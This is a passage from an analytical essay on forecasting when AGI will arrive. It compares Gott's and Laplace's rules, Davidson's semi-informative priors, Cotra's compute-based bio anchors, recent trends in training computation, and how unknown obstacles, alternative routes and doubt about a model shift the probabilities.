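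The rule has a deeper problem than its starting date. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how long the wait has lasted. Once she knows, she should take her earlier distribution for the total wait, remove the totals shorter than the wait so far, and rescale the rest. This calculation doesn't use the assumption that the present isn't special.

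A common defence of Gott's rule multiplies Jeffreys' 1/W by another 1/W, for the chance of finding a wait of length W at exactly its present age. The result, 1/W², gives Gott's rule. Caves replies that longer waits are also more likely to be in progress when somebody looks, in proportion to W, which cancels the second 1/W. To get Gott's rule, a forecaster therefore has to start with the density 1/W². That density is a defensible way to express total ignorance of timescales, but it is an assumption.

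In 1999 Caves tested how seriously Gott took the rule. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would die before reaching twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered two-to-one odds, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

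In *Space Longevity*, Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. It gave a 95% range for each leader's remaining time in office, from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times that long. The range was right in 94.55% of cases, with one undecided. Caves accepts that the rule works for a sample chosen without regard to age, which will contain about as many things near their beginning as near their end. It can still be badly wrong for a particular old dog. The range is also very wide, running from about five weeks to 156 years for a leader four years into office.

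Ignoring a known timescale can push an estimate in either direction. Gott's rule overestimated how long the dogs would live, and it underestimated a baseball team's chance of winning a title soon. By 1996 the Chicago White Sox hadn't won the World Series since 1917, so the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Treating all the major-league clubs as equally likely to win each year gives 26%.

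Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best choice only when a forecaster can't identify any timescale, and that she usually learns more by watching how a process develops than by refining the prior. Few AGI forecasters are in that position, because most know roughly how fast computing power and AI's measured abilities have grown, although they disagree about how much growth AGI requires.

A commenter on Davidson's forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested treating the forecaster as a random person interested in AGI's date instead of someone at a random time, which can give a different answer. If the number of such people grows exponentially, half of all those who ask before AGI arrives will ask during the last doubling. If their number doubles every five years, the median wait is five years. Caves' objection applies here too, because the person asking already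 knows how long the field has existed.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's revision

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, came to almost the same formula from the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes beforehand that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of a success somewhere in the next t trials is

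t / (n + 1 + t).

If each of the 70 years since 1956 counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years. If the count starts in 2012, there are 14 failed years and the chance is 40%. Both are close to Gott's figures, and the difference shrinks to zero as the trials get shorter. Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

He considers that too high because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and nobody has a good reason to choose one length over another. Two-year trials give 83% and one-month trials give 99%. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come yet. But even people who knew nothing about AI in 1956 knew that very ambitious research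 projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Davidson's "semi-informative" priors add that piece of knowledge. The forecaster chooses when the trials began, what counts as a trial, the chance that the first trial would succeed, and a number that sets how quickly failure should change her mind. He calls this last input the number of virtual successes, as though she had seen that many before she began. With a first-trial chance of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance for the next trial after n failures is

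1 / (N + n/v).

When v is 1, the value he mostly uses, the chance of success within t trials is t/(N + n + t − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, so choosing N = 300 has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to Laplace's count.

The first-trial chance matters most, and Davidson estimates it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He lists eleven major scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he takes 1/300 as a conservative figure from the comparison and 1/50 as an optimistic one. A famous mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and calls all the comparisons weak.

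His results for AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, show how this choice interacts with the starting year.

| First-trial chance | Trials began in 2000 | In 1956 | In 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 4% |
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Whether the count starts in 1956 or a more recent year makes little difference once the first-trial chance is as low as 1/300, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Very early starting years still lower the probability of AGI by 2036, but mainly because the calculation treats a year in ancient Mesopotamia as equal to a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the roughly 7,000 years between 5000 BC and 1956 count as 139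 to 220 trials. At a first-trial chance of 1/300, that probability is then about 3% instead of 0.2%.

His central estimate for 2036 is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. It averages several versions of the framework. The version that counts calendar years, as above, gives about 4%. Versions that count growth in researcher-years or computing power give more because both were growing fast. He also starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports that his central forecast reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

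The 8% covered the 16 years from 2020. In the forum post, Davidson said it would fall to about 4% if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2028. For the ten years from the end of 2026, his framework therefore gives about 5%, less than half of what Gott's rule gives when counting from 1956.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, because AI research had no clear-cut first trial and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson concedes that the assumption of repeated identical trials is unrealistic, but says it has little effect on the result, since other models built on the same judgements about difficulty and failure give figures within a factor of two. That answers the objection to the model's form, but the judgements about difficulty are still subjective, and different ones give results from 1.5% to 12% in the 1956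 column alone.

Davidson deliberately left out how good AI has become and intended readers to adjust his figures for it. In 2021 he thought this adjustment would lower the probability for the next few years, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast gives roughly even odds of something more demanding than AGI before 2028, which shows how much the same kind of evidence can now raise the probability.

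In an example from the forum post, expecting AGI to be harder at the outset raises a forecaster's later estimate of its near-term probability. In 1956 she gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule, which starts with a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial. By 2020, the failures have raised her probability that AGI is impossible to more than 90%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is under 2%. If she starts with a first-trial chance of 1/100 instead, the probability of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. The lower starting chance makes the long wait less surprising, so the failures are weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

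### One decade among many

Sceptics of near-term AGI sometimes argue that because we don't know which of a vast number of decades it will arrive in, each deserves a tiny share of the probability, far below 1%. On this view, anyone who gives the coming decade more needs strong evidence that it is exceptional.

The share for each decade depends on how many decades the sceptic counts. A share of 0.1% per decade means spreading the probability evenly over 10,000 years, which implies 90% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand. This is Humbali's mistake on a larger scale, since it turns ignorance about the date into a strong claim about the next thousand years. Even someone who gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving this century, spread evenly, has to give each decade 2.5%.

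Decades also differ in ways that take no expertise to see. Most past decades had no computers and nobody trying to build AGI, while the present one has thousands of researchers and enormous investment. Davidson uses this difference to explain why his method doesn't give alchemists a comparable chance of making gold. No serious scientific field is devoted to that goal, people failed at it for centuries, and there are good reasons to think it impossible by alchemical methods. The human brain, however, shows that general intelligence is possible.

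The sceptic can answer that fast progress doesn't show how far there is left to go. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, and nobody built an electronic one until the 1940s. If current methods are a dead end, recent progress is no reason to favour the next ten years over any others. But the sceptic then has to be very sure that they are. If she is 90% sure, and gives AGI a 0.1% chance this decade in that case and 20% otherwise, her overall probability is 2.1%, almost all of it from the possibility that she is wrong about the methods.

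A better version of the sceptic's argument counts past events instead of possible dates. Technologies that transform work and society as deeply as AGI would are very rare. Davidson assumes there have been two so far, weights each year of history by how much technological progress it contained, and concludes that the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130. That caps the chance for a decade at about 7%, compared with the sceptic's fraction of a percent and the 42% that Gott's rule gives from 2012.

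## Uncertainty about how much computing power AGI needs

Gott's rule treats next year like any other year of waiting. A forecaster who has watched computing power grow can ask instead how much computation it would take to train AGI. If she is unsure, she spreads her probability over orders of magnitude of this requirement, one order of magnitude being a factor of ten, and then estimates when AI developers will cross each one. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year is then roughly

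(probability per order of magnitude) × (orders of magnitude crossed that year).

If a forecaster gives each order of magnitude of computing power a 10% chance of containing the requirement, a year in which developers scale up tenfold has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, and a year in which they scale up by 60% has a 2% chance. Her probability is highest in the years of fastest growth because developers get through more of the possible requirements in those years, not because she knows more about them.

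### Cotra's 2020 method

The best-known use of this method is Ajeya Cotra's Open Philanthropy report, which Yudkowsky's dialogue attacked. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. Because nobody agrees on what counts as "training" a brain, she weighted six answers, which she called anchors. She measured each in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and assumed 2020 algorithms.

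| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A model as fast as a brain, which needs up to 17 minutes of experience to tell whether a change helped | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
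| Neural network, medium tasks | As for short tasks, but up to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | As for short tasks, but up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so even the lowest anchor was five orders of magnitude higher.

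Cotra then estimated how fast developers would close the gap. She assumed that from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, leveling off once it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

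The result was about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. The probability rises by about 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.6 points a year over the next 50 years. The rate drops partly because of the limits on spending and prices, and partly because developers would already have passed the most heavily weighted anchors by 2050.

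Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days barely changes Bio Anchors' estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This is true for the middle of the forecast, but the early years depend much more on the low anchors. The lifetime anchor alone could have supplied up to five of the eight percentage points of probability before 2030.

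Cotra's model used a wide range for the requirement but single values for how fast computing prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought this made its forecast overconfident. If the requirement is probably about eight orders of magnitude away, give or take two, and developers are equally likely to cross two or six orders by some date, they have an 8% chance of meeting it. If they are certain to cross four, the chance is 2%.

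### The window before 2030

The growth rates are now much better known than in 2020. These are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| What is growing | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.17 |

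Better algorithms add to the first row. Alexander reports an earlier Epoch AI estimate that training computation grew 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms made it three times as effective each year, for a total of 10.7-fold, or about one order of magnitude a year. Cotra's model had assumed 3.6-fold growth a year from both sources combined, which is little more than half an order of magnitude. This slower growth is the main reason its date now looks too late.

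Training computation is growing faster than the supply of chips and much faster than chips are getting cheaper. Developers have kept this up by spending more, taking a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer, all of which have limits.

The limit on training time may come first. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the time leading models spend in training had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months wouldn't make economic sense. Developers would reach that length around 2027. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added enough chips to make up the difference.

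The leading AI companies can keep increasing their share of the world's chips for a few more years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies grow at OpenAI's rate and the world total keeps growing threefold, their combined share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years.

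After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because flat spending would still add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

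Larger computing projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. On the existing trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but these delays would push it to about 2035.

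This slowdown isn't visible yet. The 2025 article assumed that OpenAI's computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, with Anthropic spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. An August analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The trends appear set to continue through 2030.

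Growth after 2030 is harder to predict. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

### This decade or bust

In a June 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and added, "It's either this decade or bust." Training computation had been growing more than fourfold a year, he argued, and limits on chips, power, and the share of GDP spent on training would keep that growth from continuing beyond 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He expected the yearly probability of AGI to fall sharply then.

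Patel immediately softened "bust" to a lower probability per year. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032, just after the window closes.

The slowdown also gives his distribution its long tail. If developers crossed one order of magnitude every year forever, a bell curve over the requirement would become a bell curve over calendar years, with no skew. Slower growth after 2030 stretches only the later part of the curve.

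To see how much the width of the forecast matters, suppose developers cross one order of magnitude a year from now to the end of 2030, four in total, and 0.4 a year after that. The slower rate is about what would remain if budgets stopped growing, chips kept getting cheaper at the present rate and algorithms improved half as fast as now. Such a slowdown in algorithms is plausible because finding better ones takes experiments that need computing power.

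The forecaster's estimate of the computing power AGI needs follows a bell curve, with a median eight orders of magnitude above today's level. If the standard deviation is two orders, AGI arrives by 2030 only if the requirement is at least two standard deviations below the median, and the chance of that is about 2%. If the standard deviation is four orders, the requirement has to be only one standard deviation below, and the chance is 16%. But 2% of that wider curve lies below today's level, where AGI would already exist. Removing this part and rescaling the rest gives (15.9 − 2.3)/(100 − 2.3), or about 14%.

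The table continues the example to the end of 2036 and adds a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly, starting at today's level.

| Belief about the requirement | By end of 2030 (4 orders) | By end of 2036, with the slowdown (6.4 orders) | By end of 2036, without it (10 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, median 8, standard deviation 2 | 2% | 21% | 84% |
| Bell curve, median 8, standard deviation 4 | 14% | 33% | 68% |
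| Bell curve, median 8, standard deviation 8 | 18% | 31% | 52% |
| Even spread, 0 to 12 orders | 33% | 53% | 83% |
| Even spread, 0 to 20 orders | 20% | 32% | 50% |

On the bell curve, raising the standard deviation from two to four makes AGI by 2030 six times as likely. For the even spread, raising the top from 12 to 20 orders of magnitude cuts the chance from 33% to 20%. The results differ because the bell curve widens around a fixed median, while the even spread starts at zero and can only widen upwards, which moves its median from 6 orders to 10. The same difference arises between fixing the median date and fixing the earliest date.

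As it widens, the bell curve eventually behaves like the even spread. At a standard deviation of eight orders of magnitude, 16% of the curve lies below today's level, and removing that part raises the median to 9.6 orders above today's level. At a standard deviation of 16, the chance of AGI by 2030 is back down to 13%. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore can't raise this forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 above about 18% unless she also lowers her median.

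In the last column, widening the bell curve has the opposite effect. Without a slowdown, developers pass the median in 2034, so a wider curve makes AGI by 2036 less likely. Whether the fast growth lasts also matters more than the curve's width. With a standard deviation of four, the slowdown lowers the ten-year chance of AGI from 68% to 33%.

With the slowdown, this forecaster's median date is around the end of 2040. Both this forecaster and the one with a lognormal timeline and a median of 2040 give AGI about a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2036. For the end of 2030, this forecaster gives a 14% chance and the lognormal forecaster only 6%. Reasoning from computation therefore adds little to the ten-year probability but more than doubles the four-year one.

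The same curve doesn't quite fit Patel's "this decade or bust" either, because the yearly chance falls from 5% in 2030 to under 3% in 2031 but climbs back to 4% by 2040 as developers slowly approach the most likely requirements. The phrase fits better if the requirement is probably close, or if every order of magnitude is equally likely. With an even spread over 12 orders of magnitude, the yearly chance drops from 8% to 3% and stays there until about 2050.

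### Cotra's estimate for the easy years

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the moderator asked Cotra how likely AGI was to arrive before the easy scaling ran out. She said that companies had been spending sums that were trivial to them, but that within three to four years a single training run would cost tens of billions of dollars. She gave about a 25% chance that by then AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. After that, she expected progress to still depend on computation but to slow, because further scaling would require building more data centres, chip factories and factories for the machines that make chips.

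Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach AGI before the spare capacity ran out. The moderator thought disagreements like this probably explained some of the gap between their medians, but not most of it. When a fast period precedes a slow one, a small increase in the estimated requirement can move a lot of probability from the first few years to much later ones.

The three to four years are now ending. Cotra, who moved her median to 2040 in 2022 and has since joined METR, has become less sure that the next few years are safe. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gave about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely within three or five years. She no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out soon.

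She changed her view because of models' measured performance on software tasks, not evidence about computation. In January she had predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for one released two and a half months earlier, and she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. Such measurements provide some evidence about how far away AGI is without requiring anyone to guess how much computation it took to train a brain.

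### Ideas that computation doesn't supply

The method assumes that enough computation, with steadily improving algorithms, will produce AGI. The main objection is that AGI may need an idea nobody has had yet. Patel thinks the missing idea may be a way for models to learn on the job. He wrote that today's models don't improve with practice as a human employee does, and he saw no obvious way to add this to them. Even ideas that look simple afterwards can take a while. For example, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the first OpenAI model built by training on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

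Cotra had answered a version of this objection in 2023. She said that before seeing any evidence, one might have given equal odds to two views. The first was that AI becomes steadily more interesting as computation grows. The second was that it stays uninteresting however much computation it gets, because researchers lack some deep insight. She thought the evidence since then should move people strongly towards the first view. Erdil replied that he expected more computation to make AI more interesting even if scaling could never produce AGI. Progress so far refutes the view that scaling does nothing, but it is weaker evidence about whether scaling is enough.

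One *AI 2027* author gave a different answer in the comments on Patel's post, arguing that algorithmic progress will accelerate once AI writes software better than any person. An idea that seems likely to come in 2032 could then arrive within months. On this view, a missing idea delays AGI only if AI needs the idea before it can help find it.

The forecaster can include the objection by giving it a weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that scaling isn't enough. If she uses Davidson's framework for that case, which gives 5% for the next ten years, her probability of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 33% to about 25%, and her probability by 2030 falls from 14% to roughly 10%.

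Some sceptics complain that people would still expect AGI in a decade or so even if the present approach failed. They argue that the success of language models shortened most people's timelines, so the failure of language models should lengthen them again. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding out how it learns.

The forecaster has a reason not to fall all the way back to 5%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in another comment on Patel's post that a human lifetime takes about 3×10²³ FLOP, while developers would soon use 10²⁷ FLOP for a single training run. If someone finds a way of learning as efficient as the brain's, the hardware for it already exists. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for the same lifetime, so the estimate is loose. Still, today's researchers can test such an idea at full scale, which researchers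 in earlier decades couldn't do. If the forecaster raises her fallback from 5% to 20% for this reason, her ten-year probability comes to 29%.

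## Unknown obstacles and unknown accelerators

A forecaster can weigh a known obstacle, such as a missing idea, but many people who expect AGI late worry more about obstacles that nobody has named. They think whatever a forecaster has left out is much more likely to delay AGI than to speed it up.

The best argument for expecting AGI later because of unknown obstacles is that a complex system works only if all its essential parts do. A forecaster lists what AGI requires, such as more computing power, better algorithms and enough data. If she has missed something, it is probably another requirement, and it can delay AGI even if everything on her list arrives on time. Since she can't find every missing requirement by thinking harder, she should move her dates later, even though she can't say what will cause the delay.

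Erdil came close to this view in the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*. He thought it quite plausible that forecasters were missing something important, even though any particular candidate they could name was unlikely to be it. He gave the example of his own mistake in treating Cotra's evolution anchor as a solid upper limit on the computation AGI needs, since evolution did produce intelligence. He later noticed a selection effect. Only beings on planets where evolution produced intelligence can ask how hard it was, so its success on Earth may have taken unusual luck. The correction turned out to make no practical difference, but he hadn't known that when he trusted the limit.

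### Four years or longer

Cotra made a narrower claim in the same dialogue, when Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was four years away. She doubted several things his scenario relied on, noting that models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples, behaved erratically on strange inputs, and had been turned into useful products more slowly than she had expected. She said that when the question is whether AGI takes four years or longer, doubt on any such point favours "longer", and "there's little room for it to push in the other direction".

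She was right about that question because Kokotajlo's scenario already reached AGI in about four years. An unexpected delay would change the answer from "within four years", but an unexpected speed-up would not.

Even balanced surprises have this effect. Suppose AGI takes four years if nothing unexpected happens, and surprises are equally likely to halve the wait, leave it unchanged or double it. The wait is then two, four or eight years, and the chance of AGI within four years falls from 100% to 67%. If AGI would otherwise take 20 years, the same surprises give waits of 10, 20 or 40 years, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises from zero to 33%.

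Another participant asked why Cotra's point should hold for four years but not for 20. Cotra replied that it wouldn't be insane to apply it to 20, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over 20 years than over four. This claim about how fast societies change gives her a reason to doubt four-year scenarios that doesn't depend on how unsure she is.

Halstead applied the same logic to a shorter period in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. He was estimating how long AI would take to get from automating coding to matching top experts at nearly everything. To allow for bottlenecks that the group's model might be missing, he added a 25% chance that one of them rules out any transition shorter than six months. He expected this to matter mostly for very fast transitions, since a six-month minimum makes no difference to one that takes three years. The group had recently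 found one such bottleneck, the time it takes to train a new AI system after each improvement in algorithms, which its earlier model had ignored.

### Whether surprises are usually bad

In the comments on the dialogue, one reader said their experience of unknown unknowns came mostly from civil engineering and bringing consumer products to market, where most surprises are obstacles. Another commenter replied that unknown unknowns should spread a forecast in both directions, because there are unknown accelerators as well as unknown blockers. This commenter considered it a huge mistake to spread the forecast only toward later dates, as many people do.

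The engineer conceded that chip density and solar panel efficiency don't fit the pattern, since surprises there seemed balanced or even tilted towards faster progress. The explanation in the thread was that the fields don't differ, but people are too optimistic about how long their own projects will take, so reality looks full of obstacles.

Optimism probably explains part of it, but the goals also differ. A bridge can't open until it meets every requirement, and unusually good steel won't make up for a missing permit. Many separate improvements can raise solar efficiency, so a disappointing one matters less if another does better than expected.

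The general ability of AI models rises through many partly interchangeable improvements, as solar efficiency does. But a single lasting weakness can keep AI from meeting a strict definition of AGI. Erdil expected weaknesses of that sort. In 2023 he noted that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and he worried that similar gaps would appear when companies tried to replace workers throughout the economy.

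Cotra agreed that the gaps would exist but thought AI could work around some of them. She compared the first AI able to replace an OpenAI engineer to a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. Training would give the AI similar instincts for coding, although it would learn unfamiliar skills much less efficiently than a person. It could still speed up AI research, which could then close the remaining gaps.

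### Required steps and alternative routes

An overlooked requirement is one more thing that must happen before AGI arrives, while an overlooked route is one more way to reach it, and any one route is enough.

If AGI needs three independent advances, each with a 34% chance of being ready within ten years, the chance of having all three by then is 0.34³, or 4%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.66³, or 71%. A fourth advance, also with a 34% chance, would lower the first figure to 1.3% if it were another requirement, or raise the second to 81% if it were another route.

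If each of three items has a median of 15 years and a sigma of 1, the median wait is 34 years for the last to arrive and under seven years for the first. Real projects combine both cases. For example, if AGI needs two things and there are two independent routes to each, the chance of having both within ten years is 32%, almost the same as for a single item.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because the items aren't independent. More money and computing power would help nearly every part of AI research, and a war in Taiwan would hurt nearly every part. Suppose conditions are good in half of possible futures, where each item has a 60% chance, and bad in the other half, where each has 8%. The average is still 34%.

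| Chance of AGI within ten years | Independent items | Items that share good or bad conditions | Items that always arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 4% | 11% | 34% |
| Any one enough | 71% | 58% | 34% |

An unknown factor probably depends on the same conditions as the factors already listed, so adding it should change the forecast less than it would if we treated the factors as independent and multiplied their probabilities.

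Overlooked routes to AGI are also less likely to succeed within ten years because they need time to mature. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 that doesn't rely on scaling up language models. Two years later he said it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. A route that nobody has begun is unlikely to be quicker. But forecasters may also overlook a route that its developers have worked on for years, because it hasn't yet produced anything impressive. Large language models attracted little public attention in 2018 and were the centre of the field within seven years.

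The factors a forecaster has overlooked also depend on which ones she has already included. Cotra's 2020 model didn't account for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson later built a model that estimated the computing requirement in the same way but added this effect. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gave a date of 2040 and Cotra's gave 2050, though Davidson also chose his own settings, so the added effect may not explain the whole difference.

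The timeline model behind *AI 2027* already included that speed-up, and mainly left out things that would slow progress. It assumed that improving software doesn't get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and it ignored the computing power that experiments need. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project corrected these mistakes and lowered several other estimates, which delayed its predicted date for AI that outperforms a company's best programmers by about five years.

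### Doubt about the whole model

A forecaster can also doubt her model as a whole, without having any particular omission in mind. If she gives the model a weight of w, her probability of AGI by some date is

w × (probability if the model is right) + (1 − w) × (probability if it is wrong).

Doubting a model moves a forecast to a point between the model's probability and the one the forecaster would hold without the model, which may be higher or lower.

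Erdil's doubt about the computation-based framework lowered his near-term probability of AGI. He gave the framework even odds of being right, and said that if he trusted it fully he would more or less agree with Cotra. A lognormal distribution with her 2023 median of 13 years and a sigma of 1 gives a 40% chance of AGI within ten years. If the chance is 10% when the framework is wrong, weighting the two cases equally gives 25%.

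His dates for the case where the framework fails were probably later than that 10% implies. He gave AGI a one-in-three chance of taking more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of taking more than 175. Cotra's forecast puts very little probability that far out, so nearly all of those chances must come from the half of the mixture where the framework fails. In that half, the chance of AGI taking more than 75 years would have to be about 60%.

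A sceptic's own model might give a 5% chance of AGI within ten years. If she gives a fifth of her weight to a 40% estimate, her probability rises to 12%. Both forecasters have become less sure of their models, but his probability has fallen by 15 points while hers has more than doubled.

Choosing the alternative is the difficult part. Erdil compared his caution to that of gamblers who stake only a fraction of what the Kelly formula recommends. The formula gives the share of their money that bettors should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. For a yes-or-no bet, staking a fraction of that amounts to averaging their own probability with the one implied by the odds. There are no clear odds on AGI to average with. Erdil put little weight on financial markets, because he found it hard to say what prices would look like if investors did expect AGI soon.

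In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The remaining 25%, for after 2045 or never, mostly covers the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", with some allowance for smart people who expect much slower progress. If he dropped that 25% and rescaled the rest, his probability by 2034 would rise from 50% to 67%.

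Putting the doubt there is reasonable for someone with a median of 2034, since many more years come after that date than before it. But Alexander also calls the speed at which AI will improve itself one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and this uncertainty could work in either direction. Self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power, or progress could "go vertical".

In December 2025, two forecasters using the same model dealt with their doubts differently. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model and later judged his corrected date more accurate than the model's.

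Kokotajlo kept his median and widened his forecast on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. He had felt that he should forecast a later date out of caution, but he also had private information suggesting an earlier one.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that over the following three months Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. New evidence had offset roughly the year and a half that Lifland had added for unknowns. One episode can't show which correction was better, since a forecaster can be right to allow for obstacles that don't appear.

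### Long chains of required steps

Some very low forecasts come from listing the steps that AGI requires and multiplying their probabilities. In 2023 two forecasters used this method to argue that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They gave a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would exist, a 40% chance that AI could then learn fast enough, and a 16% chance that running it would cost less than $25 an hour. These three probabilities multiply to under 4%. The remaining steps, none of which they rated above 95%, lowered the total to 0.4%.

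One of the two defended the figure as a product of humility, saying it was so small because they were quite unsure about each step. He thought his opponents were the confident ones.

Ignorance about the steps to AGI doesn't justify near certainty that it won't arrive. Someone who knew nothing about ten required steps might give each a 50% chance, and multiplying these would give AGI about a 0.1% chance of arriving. If she split each step into two and gave each new step 50%, she would be even surer that it won't arrive. Humbali's argument from entropy had a similar flaw, since its result depended on how many years he counted.

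Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high forecast. Every route to AGI has to fail for it not to arrive by 2043. A forecaster who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 70% chance of failing gets a 97% chance that at least one succeeds.

A critic of the estimate objected that a good result on one step can make up for a poor one on another. If five independent quantities each follow a bell curve, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2. Very efficient algorithms would likewise make up for expensive chips, so a list that requires separate success on both leaves out many ways to succeed.

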